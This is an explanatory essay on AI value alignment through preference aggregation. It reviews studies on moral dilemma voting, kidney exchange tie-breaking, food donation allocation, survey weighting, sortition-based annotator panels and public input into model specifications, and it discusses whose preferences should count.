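Such cases seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the program's choice with a Borda vote among the individual models, which they estimated by sampling. The two agreed 98.2 percent of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1 percent when there were ten. But both choices came from the models, so the comparison doesn't test whether the models match the people. Noothigattu and colleagues note that they couldn't test this for the group's decisions, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen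 together.

The models of individual voters may be unreliable. Each model has 23 weights but was fitted to only about 14 answers. Some set of weights can usually reproduce so few answers perfectly, and doubling every weight then makes the fit even better. The answers therefore can't determine how large a voter's weights should be, although larger weights give that voter more influence on the average. In a test on artificial data with 20 features, the group decision was right 74.6 percent of the time with 30 answers per voter and 88.2 percent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters, which is plausible for random mistakes but not for mistakes that many voters share, such as misunderstanding the pictures.

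Another weakness of the model is that its score is a weighted sum. Saving five women counts for exactly five times as much as saving one, and crossing on a red light carries the same penalty for a child as for an adult, so the model can't represent a voter who would excuse the child. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses the same data to address this problem. It uses complex machine-learning models to guide the construction of simpler ones that predict people's choices well and that researchers can still explain.

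A better model would still learn whatever preferences the survey questions elicited. The Moral Machine included questions about gender and profession, so a program that follows its data uses both to decide who lives. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether a program should use these factors.

### Estimating individuals from their group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, dealt with the shortage of answers by letting people's models inform each other. They reduced the characters to 18 more abstract features, such as being young, female or a doctor. They then assumed that the weights of each person i come from a bell curve for that person's group g:

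wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Kim and colleagues call the mean, w_g, the group norm. Their model is Chajewska and Koller's model of the prenatal patients with one subpopulation, fitted to choices instead of stated utilities, so under it a person's answer about infants can also be evidence of how much they value pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 people from a pool of ten thousand. They fitted it to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the remaining five. It predicted better than two models that gave everyone the same weights, so accounting for individual differences helped even with eight answers per person. It also beat a model that learned each person's weights from that person's answers alone, and therefore didn't improve as the sample grew.

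The test treated everyone in a sample as one group, so it doesn't show that countries, or any other groups, are the right ones to use. A second analysis gives some support for learning from response times. Among 1,727 people in the United States, those facing a dilemma the model rated as a close call took longer to answer.

Kim and colleagues do not address how to combine people's weights into a decision, and suggest using the method of Noothigattu and colleagues for that step. The two projects fit together well because the first produces better individual models, which the second needs.

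### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. A computer program looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant, and often several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used surveyed values to break these ties.

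The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to each list four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had used it as an example. Behaviour affecting health, such as drinking, came second and general health third. Having dependants was a distant fourth, with 18 mentions, and the researchers dropped it.

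The researchers used the top three attributes to create eight imaginary patients, and 289 other participants chose one patient from every possible pair. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices, in the form where the chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores.

| Patient | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
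| Aged 30, rarely drank, had skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, had skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, had skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, had skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

"Healthy" here means having no major problem besides kidney disease, and the skin cancer was in remission.

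The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants without using the scores. It then uses the scores only to choose among the sets of swaps that reach this number, picking the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching twenty times. The program matched about 62 percent of patients with or without the scores, so the scores changed only which patients it matched. Without the scores, it matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate. With them, it matched the young, healthy patients who rarely drank nearly twice as often as the old, heavy-drinking patients who had had cancer.

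Almost all of this change was among pairs that are hard to match, those where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match whatever their scores. Depending on their blood type, a 70-year-old who used to drink heavily would therefore lose much of their chance of a transplant or almost none of it, and nobody had asked the participants whether they wanted that.

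Another problem, which Noothigattu and colleagues call the main limitation of the approach, is that a Bradley–Terry score reflects only how reliably people choose one patient over another. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but society doesn't necessarily gain nine times as much from the transplant. Taken literally, the scores in the table imply that giving the top patient a transplant is worth more than giving one to each of the other seven, whose scores add up to only 0.48.

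Freedman and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the simulation with scores that kept the same order but ran in equal steps from 1 down to 0.993. The results were nearly identical. The order was enough because the program used the scores only to break ties. If it could have accepted fewer transplants in order to favor certain patients, the size of the scores would have mattered a great deal.

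The researchers don't recommend using these scores in a real exchange. The participants may not represent the public, and no medical expert told them the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. A real system would also need to consider more than two ages. Fitting one set of scores to all 289 people also treats their disagreements as noise. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), used a model from economics that lets preferences vary from person to person.

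### Stakeholders' models vote on food donations

The people who answered these two surveys had little stake in the results. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead worked for a year with people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and canteens call the charity when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Sending food where people need it most could mean longer drives, so the charity wanted help with the trade-off.

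The researchers built 23 models, one for each participating staff member, volunteer, donor or recipient organisation (one couple shared a model). Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, poverty rate and the date of their last donation. These features came from earlier interviews about what a fair allocation would be. Most participants answered 40 to 50 questions in the first session, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100. The researchers fitted the same kind of linear model as Noothigattu and colleagues, but with several times as many answers per person and about a third as many features.

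Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each feature. The 15 who finished every session compared their rules with a model fitted to their answers, and ten chose the fitted model as the one that represented them better. On 50 new questions, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 percent of a participant's choices, compared with 78 percent for the written rules. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but linear models were the most accurate. This partly answers the complaint that linear models are too simple, at least for a decision with eight features and about a hundred answers per person.

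One participant chose written rules that predicted 76 percent of his answers over a fitted model that predicted 90 percent, because he thought policy should come from principles. The method of asking also affected the values that even a single, cooperative person expressed. One of the charity's staff found that she emphasised poverty and income when writing rules but travel time when comparing pairs. She chose the fitted model, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

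When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the eligible organisations, and the program combines the rankings using the Borda count. All but one participant wanted some groups to have more votes than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Because only three staff members took part, each had about eight times as many votes as a donor.

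Lee and colleagues tested the program by replaying 1,760 donations from 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| | Human dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
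| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more equal distribution is weak evidence that the program captured anybody's values, because choosing recipients at random was more equal still, with a Gini index of 32. Any method that considered the whole list would have been more equal than dispatchers who kept returning to the organisations they remembered. The poverty figures are better evidence, because the program favoured poorer areas without lengthening drives, as the participants had wanted, while the dispatchers' choices had roughly the same poverty profile as random ones.

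The replay applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers work under. It also doesn't predict exactly what would happen in use, because the real system shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations and lets them decide. Almost all the participants liked this arrangement. One said a computer would never know that somebody at one place loves peaches and makes peach pies.

The participants were volunteers who answered an email, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that recipients generally don't know how the deliveries work and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. These reasons are understandable, but the study still left out the group with the most to gain or lose.

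### Simulated juries from three centuries

A survey can also go out of date. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a way for a language model to keep up with changing values without expensive retraining. Developers learn a few basic reward functions that everybody shares and describe each annotator by a few weights on them. The language model writes several possible answers, a jury of annotators' models ranks them, and a voting rule selects one. As values change, developers ask new annotators a few questions, estimate only their weights, and add them to the pool of jurors.

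Freedman simulated all the annotators in the experiment. She represented each one by six weights, on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, which come from a moral psychology questionnaire. She set the typical weights for each century by hand. The sixteenth century was three-quarters traditionalists and one-quarter reformists, the twentieth was half traditionalists and half liberals, and the twenty-first was 70 percent progressives and 30 percent conservatives. The finding that these centuries preferred different answers about marriage therefore follows from her assumptions and isn't evidence about history.

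The estimated models ranked 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs the same way the simulated annotators would have. This was an easy test, because the simulated annotators cared only about the six things the models could represent, while real people might also care about other things.

Freedman drew 200 juries of thirty from each century and from all three together, and had them vote on three questions under four voting rules. Juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under every rule, but for the mixed juries, the four rules produced the same answer on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, plurality voting most often selected the answer that the sixteenth-century juries preferred, while the Borda count most often selected the one the twentieth-century juries preferred.

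The outcome also depended on which jurors were drawn. Instant-runoff voting, one of the rules used for the marriage question, repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Its most frequent winner won with only 41 percent of the mixed juries, so a different random draw of thirty jurors from the same pool would have produced a different answer more often than not. A developer who uses small juries on divisive questions should check how often another jury would disagree.

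Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can drift from the current population:

distance ≤ error in jurors' weights + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The distance between two groups is how far, on average, people's weights would have to shift to turn one group into the other, ignoring the overall size of each person's weights. The pool keeps jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and the population moves by at most δ per round. If ω is 5 and δ is 0.02, older jurors add at most 0.04 to the distance. Keeping more rounds makes the jury larger but more dated. The guarantee covers only values that the original reward functions can express. If people began to care about something new, such as the welfare of AI systems, new weights on the old functions might not capture it.

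### What the designers decided first

In the car, kidney and food projects, people's answers decided much less than one might expect from the word "values". The researchers had already fixed the possible options and described them by a short list of attributes. They had also limited when the answers would count. The kidney scores could only break ties, the votes would guide the car only if the law did not settle the matter, and a dispatcher could ignore the ranking of charities.

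These limits made errors in the systems much less harmful. The kidney scores greatly exaggerate how much more one patient matters than another, but the exaggeration made no difference. The limits are value judgements too, though, and the surveys mostly didn't cover them. Freedman and colleagues themselves chose to put the number of transplants first, partly because their participants had never compared, say, two older patients with one younger one. Most people may well agree with that priority.

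Leaving out an attribute is a similar judgement. Most participants in the kidney study did not consider race an acceptable factor, so the profiles didn't mention it. Lee and colleagues left out the organisations' types and addresses in case these suggested the race, age or gender of the people served. Omitting an attribute prevents a model from learning an explicit prejudice about it, but the model can still learn that prejudice indirectly through other attributes.

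A language model that answers questions on any subject has no short list of options or attributes to restrict. Its developers could still follow the same order of steps as in kidney exchange. They would first rule out answers that are unacceptable regardless of the survey results, then use people's estimated values to choose among the rest.

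## Whose preferences should the distribution represent?

At 412 Food Rescue, models of staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations voted on where food should go, but no model represented the people who ate it. More accurate models of the participants would not have fixed that. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three decisions that the designer of such a system has to make: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them, including how much weight each person gets (aggregation).

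Baum's main example is a self-driving car that can travel fast or save energy. One study found that a car's energy efficiency can vary by 13 percent depending on its programming. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, only they have standing, and everybody else has to put up with any extra pollution. Even with a single occupant, the result depends on measurement. An environmentalist who drives fast will teach the car to go fast if it records her driving, and to save energy if it asks how she thinks she should drive. If the neighbours count too, the designer has to decide whether someone who lives beside the road should get more weight than someone who rarely goes near it.

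The choice of whose preferences to count can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose the hundred people in the running example answered an online survey, but the system will serve a whole country, where only 45 percent of people hold the first utility function. The average utilities for the country are 0.45 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.55 for C, so C wins there even though A won among the survey respondents. B always averages 0.5, so the winner switches between A and C when the first group's share crosses one half.

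### Annotators, users, citizens or everyone

Most reward models represent annotators' preferences by default, because annotators supply the comparisons. Annotators have at least read the responses with some care, and a developer can train them to spot factual errors, so there is good reason to trust them on whether an explanation is correct. But this gives little reason to let them decide whether a chatbot should joke about religion, since they weren't hired for their views on that.

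Users have a stronger claim, because they live with the answers and know what they wanted help with. But what suits a user can harm other people, as the fast car does. The system's behavior also affects who uses it. If people who dislike a chatbot's tone stop using it, approval will rise in the next survey of users even though nobody has changed their mind.

A designer could instead count only the preferences of a country's citizens. Citizens can already correct bad decisions through elections and courts, so this works well for a public hospital or a benefits office. It works less well for a language model that one company offers in many countries. It also leaves out foreign residents, who live under the same decisions as citizens.

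Many people would say that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Baum calls this the procedural justification for using society's values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a related distinction between "shareholders", who build, profit from or use a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects directly or indirectly. Users count as shareholders, as the companies do, so a survey of users can miss most of the people who should have a say on this view.

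We can't list the people a decision affects until we know which option will be chosen. If A, B and C are sites for a hospital, who faces a long journey depends on which site is chosen. We could include everyone whom any of the options would affect, which for a general-purpose AI system is close to everyone alive.

Counting all of humanity avoids having to draw the line, but it lets people with nothing at stake outvote those with a lot. It also leaves some disputes about membership. Baum asks whether to include violent and antisocial people, who might, for example, teach cars to drive dangerously. Excluding them requires a definition of "antisocial", and past definitions of madness should make us nervous about trusting the current one.

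The right population depends on the decision. For a chatbot's tone, the user's own preference is enough. When a choice seriously harms other people, their preferences should count too, even if reaching them is expensive.

### Those who cannot answer

About a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen, and surveys mostly exclude them. Baum thinks this may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, because parents care a lot about their children's interests. But young people can differ from their parents on subjects a chatbot has to handle, such as attitudes to gay and transgender people.

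Future people have less protection, because psychologists and economists typically find that people value future events and generations less than present ones. If only living people have standing, future people count only to the extent that living people care about them. The same is true of animals. A robot that runs a factory farm and learns its values only from people could keep treating livestock as they are treated now, or treat them worse if it replaces farmhands who felt some sympathy for the animals.

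The best argument for including these groups is that a decision can harm them even if they can't fill in a questionnaire. The best argument against is the practical difficulty of measuring their preferences. Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, and although researchers can observe a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, they have to make sweeping assumptions to infer its values. So somebody has to answer as a proxy, and the answers will partly reflect the proxy's own values.

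When people represented by a proxy greatly outnumber those who can speak for themselves, the proxy's judgment decides the outcome. Suppose we add 900 future people to the hundred, and a committee judges that all of them would hold the second utility function. The first group's share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent, and C wins easily, so the committee's guess has overridden a majority of the people who could speak for themselves.

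If AI systems ever deserve standing, they would raise the same problem more severely, because anyone with enough computers could copy them. If each copy had a vote, the copies could outvote all humans, but Baum argues that giving them no votes might disenfranchise beings at least as sophisticated as us just because there are many of them. A designer could fix the group's total weight in advance, much as the US Senate gives each state two seats whatever its population, but the choice of that weight would be arbitrary.

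It may be better to protect those who can't answer by restricting the options. The kidney exchange program prioritized the number of transplants and used people's answers only to break ties. A designer could similarly rule out options that would be terrible for animals or future people, then let the people who can answer choose among the rest. The designer wouldn't need to invent a utility function for an animal, but someone would still have to decide what counts as terrible.

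### Equal weight or weight by stake

Suppose the forty people in the running example need hospital treatment three times a week, while the sixty go about once a year. If everyone has equal weight, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If each of the forty gets twice the weight of each of the sixty, the weighted averages are 60/140 ≈ 0.43 for A and 80/140 ≈ 0.57 for C, so C wins.

Whether weighting by stake is fair depends on what the utilities already include. On the 0-to-1 scale, a patient who needs constant treatment looks the same as someone who would mildly prefer a shorter drive, and weighting by stake restores the information that scale removes. But if the utilities were on a common scale, the forty's would already be larger, and extra weight would count their stake twice. A designer therefore has to choose the weights and the scale together.

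Giving everyone equal weight treats people as equals, which many people think matters in itself. It also removes the reason to exaggerate that everyone would have if weight depended on how strongly they said they felt. Baum points out that some people also hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything. One person may think excessive pollution is always forbidden, and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. A system that measured the strength of these views could find that both were infinite.

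These problems are smaller when the designer can check a person's stake without asking them. Records can show how often someone needs treatment and how far they live from each site. When some people clearly have much more to lose, weights based on such facts seem fairer than equal weights. When the only evidence of a person's stake is their own description, equal weights are safer.

Developers can also give people unequal weight by accident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. Preference data have a milder version of this problem. If every comparison counts equally, someone who made a hundred comparisons has five times the influence of someone who made twenty.

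### Adjusting a sample to match a population

Once a designer has chosen a target population, the people who answer may still not resemble it. This is sampling bias, and the usual remedy is to weight the answers. Suppose that half of the country's adults are under fifty, but 80 of the hundred respondents are:

| | Respondents | Hold the first utility function | Share of adults | Weight per person |
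|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under fifty | 80 | 56 (70%) | 50% | 0.625 |
| Fifty or over | 20 | 4 (20%) | 50% | 2.5 |

Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The weighted number of people with the first utility function is 56 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5 = 45, so the 60 percent in the survey becomes 45 percent in the country. This method is called poststratification, and each group is called a cell. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few older people now carry half the weight. Squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares gives 64, so the weighted survey is about as precise as an unweighted one of 64 people.

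With many attributes, some cells are empty or contain one or two people. Researchers then often use raking, which needs only the population's totals for each attribute. Raking adjusts the weights to match the age totals, then the education totals. The second adjustment can upset the match on age, so the process repeats until both fit. Neslo and Cooke's method for matching simulated stakeholders to survey responses alternated between questions in the same way. Raking gets the number of graduates and the number of older people right, but it can still get the number of older graduates wrong.

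Neither method can correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents in the same cell. Suppose that half of the country's older adults never answer online surveys, and that 80 percent of this half hold the first utility function. The true share among all older adults is then 50 percent, not 20, and the share in the whole country is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60 percent. The raw survey happened to give the correct figure, and weighting made the estimate wrong. The researcher could not detect this error from the answers, because none came from the missing half.

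How much weighting helps depends on how well the attributes predict people's views. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which controlling for region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. In Sorensen and colleagues' data, demographics predicted almost nothing about people's tolerance for toxic chatbot conversations, so demographic weights would do very little to correct a skewed sample on that subject.

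### Choosing the population to match

Weighting a survey requires choosing a target population, and statistical methods can't determine which one to choose. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Researchers usually weight surveys like this to match all adults, but Zou, who works for the company Profound, calls that "the wrong reference here". Younger and more educated people use AI more, so weighting to match all adults would make the sample of users look more like people who don't use AI.

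Zou instead estimated who the users are. For each combination of age and education, Zou multiplied the number of adults in the census data by the estimated share who use an AI assistant, then used raking to weight the survey to the resulting age and education totals. With these weights, the 1,999 responses were about as informative as 1,800 unweighted ones. Also matching the industries that users work in reduced this to about 1,300.

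The same step changes the winner in the running example. Suppose 60 percent of adults under fifty and 30 percent of older adults use AI, and that users and non-users of the same age have the same values. Two thirds of users are then under fifty, and the share of users who hold the first utility function is ⅔ × 70 + ⅓ × 20 ≈ 53 percent. A correct calculation therefore gives A for users and C for all adults.

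Zou's choice to survey only AI users makes sense for learning which assistants people use and what they would pay for privacy. It would be a bad choice for deciding whether an assistant should help someone write a message designed to manipulate a particular voter, because that voter may never have used AI. Reweighting the responses couldn't fix this, since the survey includes no non-users.

Even defining "the population of a country" involves deciding whose preferences count. Song and Hong compared a million synthetic Korean profiles, released by the company NVIDIA, with official statistics on sex, age and province. The largest error in any subgroup's share was 1.81 percentage points against the resident register for April 2026, but at most 0.56 points against the 2024 census count of Korean nationals. The results differ partly because the register includes Koreans who live abroad and this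 census count doesn't. Both exclude foreign residents, of whom the full 2024 census found about 1.9 million aged nineteen or over. A researcher who uses either source to define the population would leave all of them out of a distribution of "Korean values", perhaps without meaning to.

### Choosing annotators by lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, a lottery subject to quotas that make the assembly resemble the public. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to the people whose preferences train a language model.

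Sana and colleagues drew from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It contains people's ratings of answers from several language models, along with the raters' demographic details, which public preference datasets rarely include. Sana and colleagues used the 1,394 people who had supplied usable ratings. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, allowing each to be off by up to a tenth of its target. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

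Many lotteries would produce such panels. They used the one that makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, so that people with rare combinations of attributes aren't excluded. They tried drawing a single panel and training only on its members' comparisons. They also tried keeping everybody and weighting each person by their chance of selection, which gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw. In both methods, the number of comparisons a person made doesn't affect their total weight.

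To test the trained models, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles that Huang and colleagues had derived from the proposals and votes of about 1,000 American adults. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. The last column follows from giving every model the same number of training steps.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Rank | Passes through the data |
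|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 1 | About 20 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2 | About 12 |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 3 | About 2 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4 | About 2 |

The model trained on the panel beat the one trained on everyone 61.8 percent of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that a representative set of annotators makes a model better reflect the values of a representative public. The 61.8 percent win rate is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the weighted version, which on average has the same target as the panel, beat the unweighted one only 52.0 percent of the time. Even that small gain may come partly from giving each person one voice, which the unweighted version didn't do.

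So most of the panel's advantage must have some other source. One possibility is luck, since Sana and colleagues trained on a single panel. Another is that repeated practice on a smaller set may have helped, because the models started without any training in conversation and their ranking follows the number of passes through the data. Sana and colleagues checked this by training the two small-sample models for fewer steps. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

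The panel also shows how people in the same cell can differ. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were from Britain. A married Protestant graduate in Leeds can fill a quota for one in Ohio even if the two disagree about guns or free speech.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM dataset, found open disagreement over guardrails and over whether AI systems should behave like people. It argues that a single reward fitted to these conflicting preferences distributes utility unfairly across users and risks erasing minority views. A perfectly representative panel would still contain the same disagreements, in the same proportions as the population.

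### Public input at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the preferences of about 1,000 people with the Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave. Participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Spec.

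The participants agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the prompts and responses, and the model that stood in for the Spec had learned from human preference data.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to a consultancy's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share supported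 erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

The refusal was probably right, and it shows why standing matters. Participants were judging what a chatbot should do for the person using it. The people who would receive the targeted messages have a different interest, but nobody surveyed them as recipients. OpenAI's reviewers in effect spoke for them. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each response without weighing wider effects on society, and that it didn't ask participants about the final proposals.

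In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released the participants' reasons as a dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They had asked people to rate criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and to add their own. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria, and the researchers warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

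One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary, and others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The short version omits both requests and specifies a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Very few people in rural Senegal could have taken part, because participants had to read English.

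Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses with 982 people, including 297 newcomers to the project from 31 countries. Individual participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. The criteria matched the combined ranking of all participants on about 75 percent of pairs. The average was therefore easier to predict than the individual, as it was with the pregnant women's scores for sequences of events.

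The scoring rule for the full version multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that sixteen people rated counts only twice as much as one with the same average rating that only one person rated. This gives unusual suggestions more influence than one vote per person would. Hitzig and colleagues say that other ways of combining the ratings may be better, and they released the data partly so that people could try them.

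OpenAI has since written in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in such public feedback "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. So far, the company has made the decisions with advice from the public.

### Asking a language model instead

If reaching people in rural Senegal is expensive, a developer might ask a language model to answer as they would. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested this on 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, received a description of each person, including their country and personal values, and answered 15 questions about the person's attitudes. Suchecki and Florès then compared the models' answers with the person's own.

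The descriptions explained 19 percent of the variation in real people's answers, compared with 70 percent in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Real people with the same description often disagree because it leaves out so much about them, while simulated people with the same description mostly give the same answer.

The simulated answers represented a typical person quite well. They correlated with the estimated average answer for each description at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. But they correlated with the answers of the particular person described at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Asking the model again didn't restore the missing variety, because its repeated answers varied only 12 percent as much as real people's answers do after accounting for the descriptions.

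This is a serious defect in a method for learning a distribution. Suppose that 60 percent of the people fitting each description held the first utility function. A simulator that always gave the typical answer would assign that function to everyone and miss the other 40 percent. The real models are less extreme, but they err in the same direction. Their answers also varied along about five independent dimensions instead of nearly ten, so an algorithm looking for subpopulations would probably find too few groups, with too little variation within each.

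Both models were well behind the best available by the time the study appeared, and newer ones may do better. But any model given only these descriptions lacks the information they leave out, so at best it could reproduce how much people who share a description disagree. Checking this would require real answers from those people.

Simulation seems most misleading for people whom surveys miss, because there is the least evidence to correct it. Suchecki and Florès recommend simulated respondents for testing questionnaires and comparing broad groups, but advise against using them to study differences within a group. In the *Agentic-Priors* experiments, small surveys of real people gave better priors than a language model's guesses, so if a developer can find even a few dozen people in the missing group, it is worth asking them.

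### Who decides who counts?

Another survey, asking people whose preferences should count, would not settle this, because somebody has to choose whom to ask, and the result can depend on that choice. Suppose there are 100 users and 100 non-users. Seventy of the users and ten of the non-users want only users to count, and the rest want everyone to count. A survey of the users would come out 70 to 30 for counting only users, while a survey of all 200 people would come out 120 to 80 for counting everyone. Each group would choose itself, and if we ran a further survey to decide between the two groups, we would again have to choose whom to ask.

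Baum gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. The food charity had the same problem on a small scale. Participants decided how much voting power each group should have, but the researchers had already chosen the participants and counted their opinions equally.

Baum argues that designers can't avoid making ethical decisions by using society's values, as some hope to, because someone must first decide whose values count. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) adds that this choice is open to abuse. Designers could count only their allies' values or ask loaded questions. If a system followed the values of everyone currently alive, somebody could even change its behaviour by killing people who disagreed with them. Baum concludes that explaining why this would be wrong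 requires an ethical standard separate from the survivors' values.

Some starting points are better than others, despite the regress. The regress shows only that a survey can't be the final justification for whom to include, which is also true of the first election under any new constitution. We can still give reasons for including someone, such as that a decision could seriously harm them. It is also safer to start with a wide electorate than a narrow one, because the people a mistake would hurt can object.

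Sometimes the question doesn't need to be settled, because every plausible population gives the same result. In the running example, the result depends only on whether the first group makes up more than half of the target population. If it is a majority among users, among citizens and among everyone affected, A wins whichever population is chosen. A developer can check this by recalculating the result for each plausible population. The developer should name the populations before seeing any answers, since otherwise it could pick the one that produces the result it wants.

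When the populations disagree, someone has to choose between them and defend the choice. At present, the company that trains the model usually chooses. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes this as "private, unaccountable sovereignty" and calls for regulatory oversight and public participation. Citizens can replace the government that appointed a regulator, so the regulator has a better claim than a company to decide whose preferences count within its own country. It has no such claim over the model's users in other countries, and no existing body is accountable to all of the model's users.

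## Are the preferences people report the values an AI system should follow?

Asking the right people doesn't help much if their answers don't express what they value. Some people may answer without having a view, and others may hold a firm view that would do harm if an AI system acted on it.

### Inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in PRISM, the dataset from which Sana and colleagues drew their panel, and in PluriHarms, where people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to a chatbot is. They searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores.

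By this measure, 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms.

These overall rates are hard to trust. The average difference across all the PRISM pairs was 23.7 points, which is possible only if the fifth of pairs counted as inconsistent differed by more than 58 points on average. Yet the 44 pairs the researchers examined most closely differed by an average of 35. The PluriHarms figures all come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, one prompt was worse than the other, so rating them 15 points apart could be reasonable.

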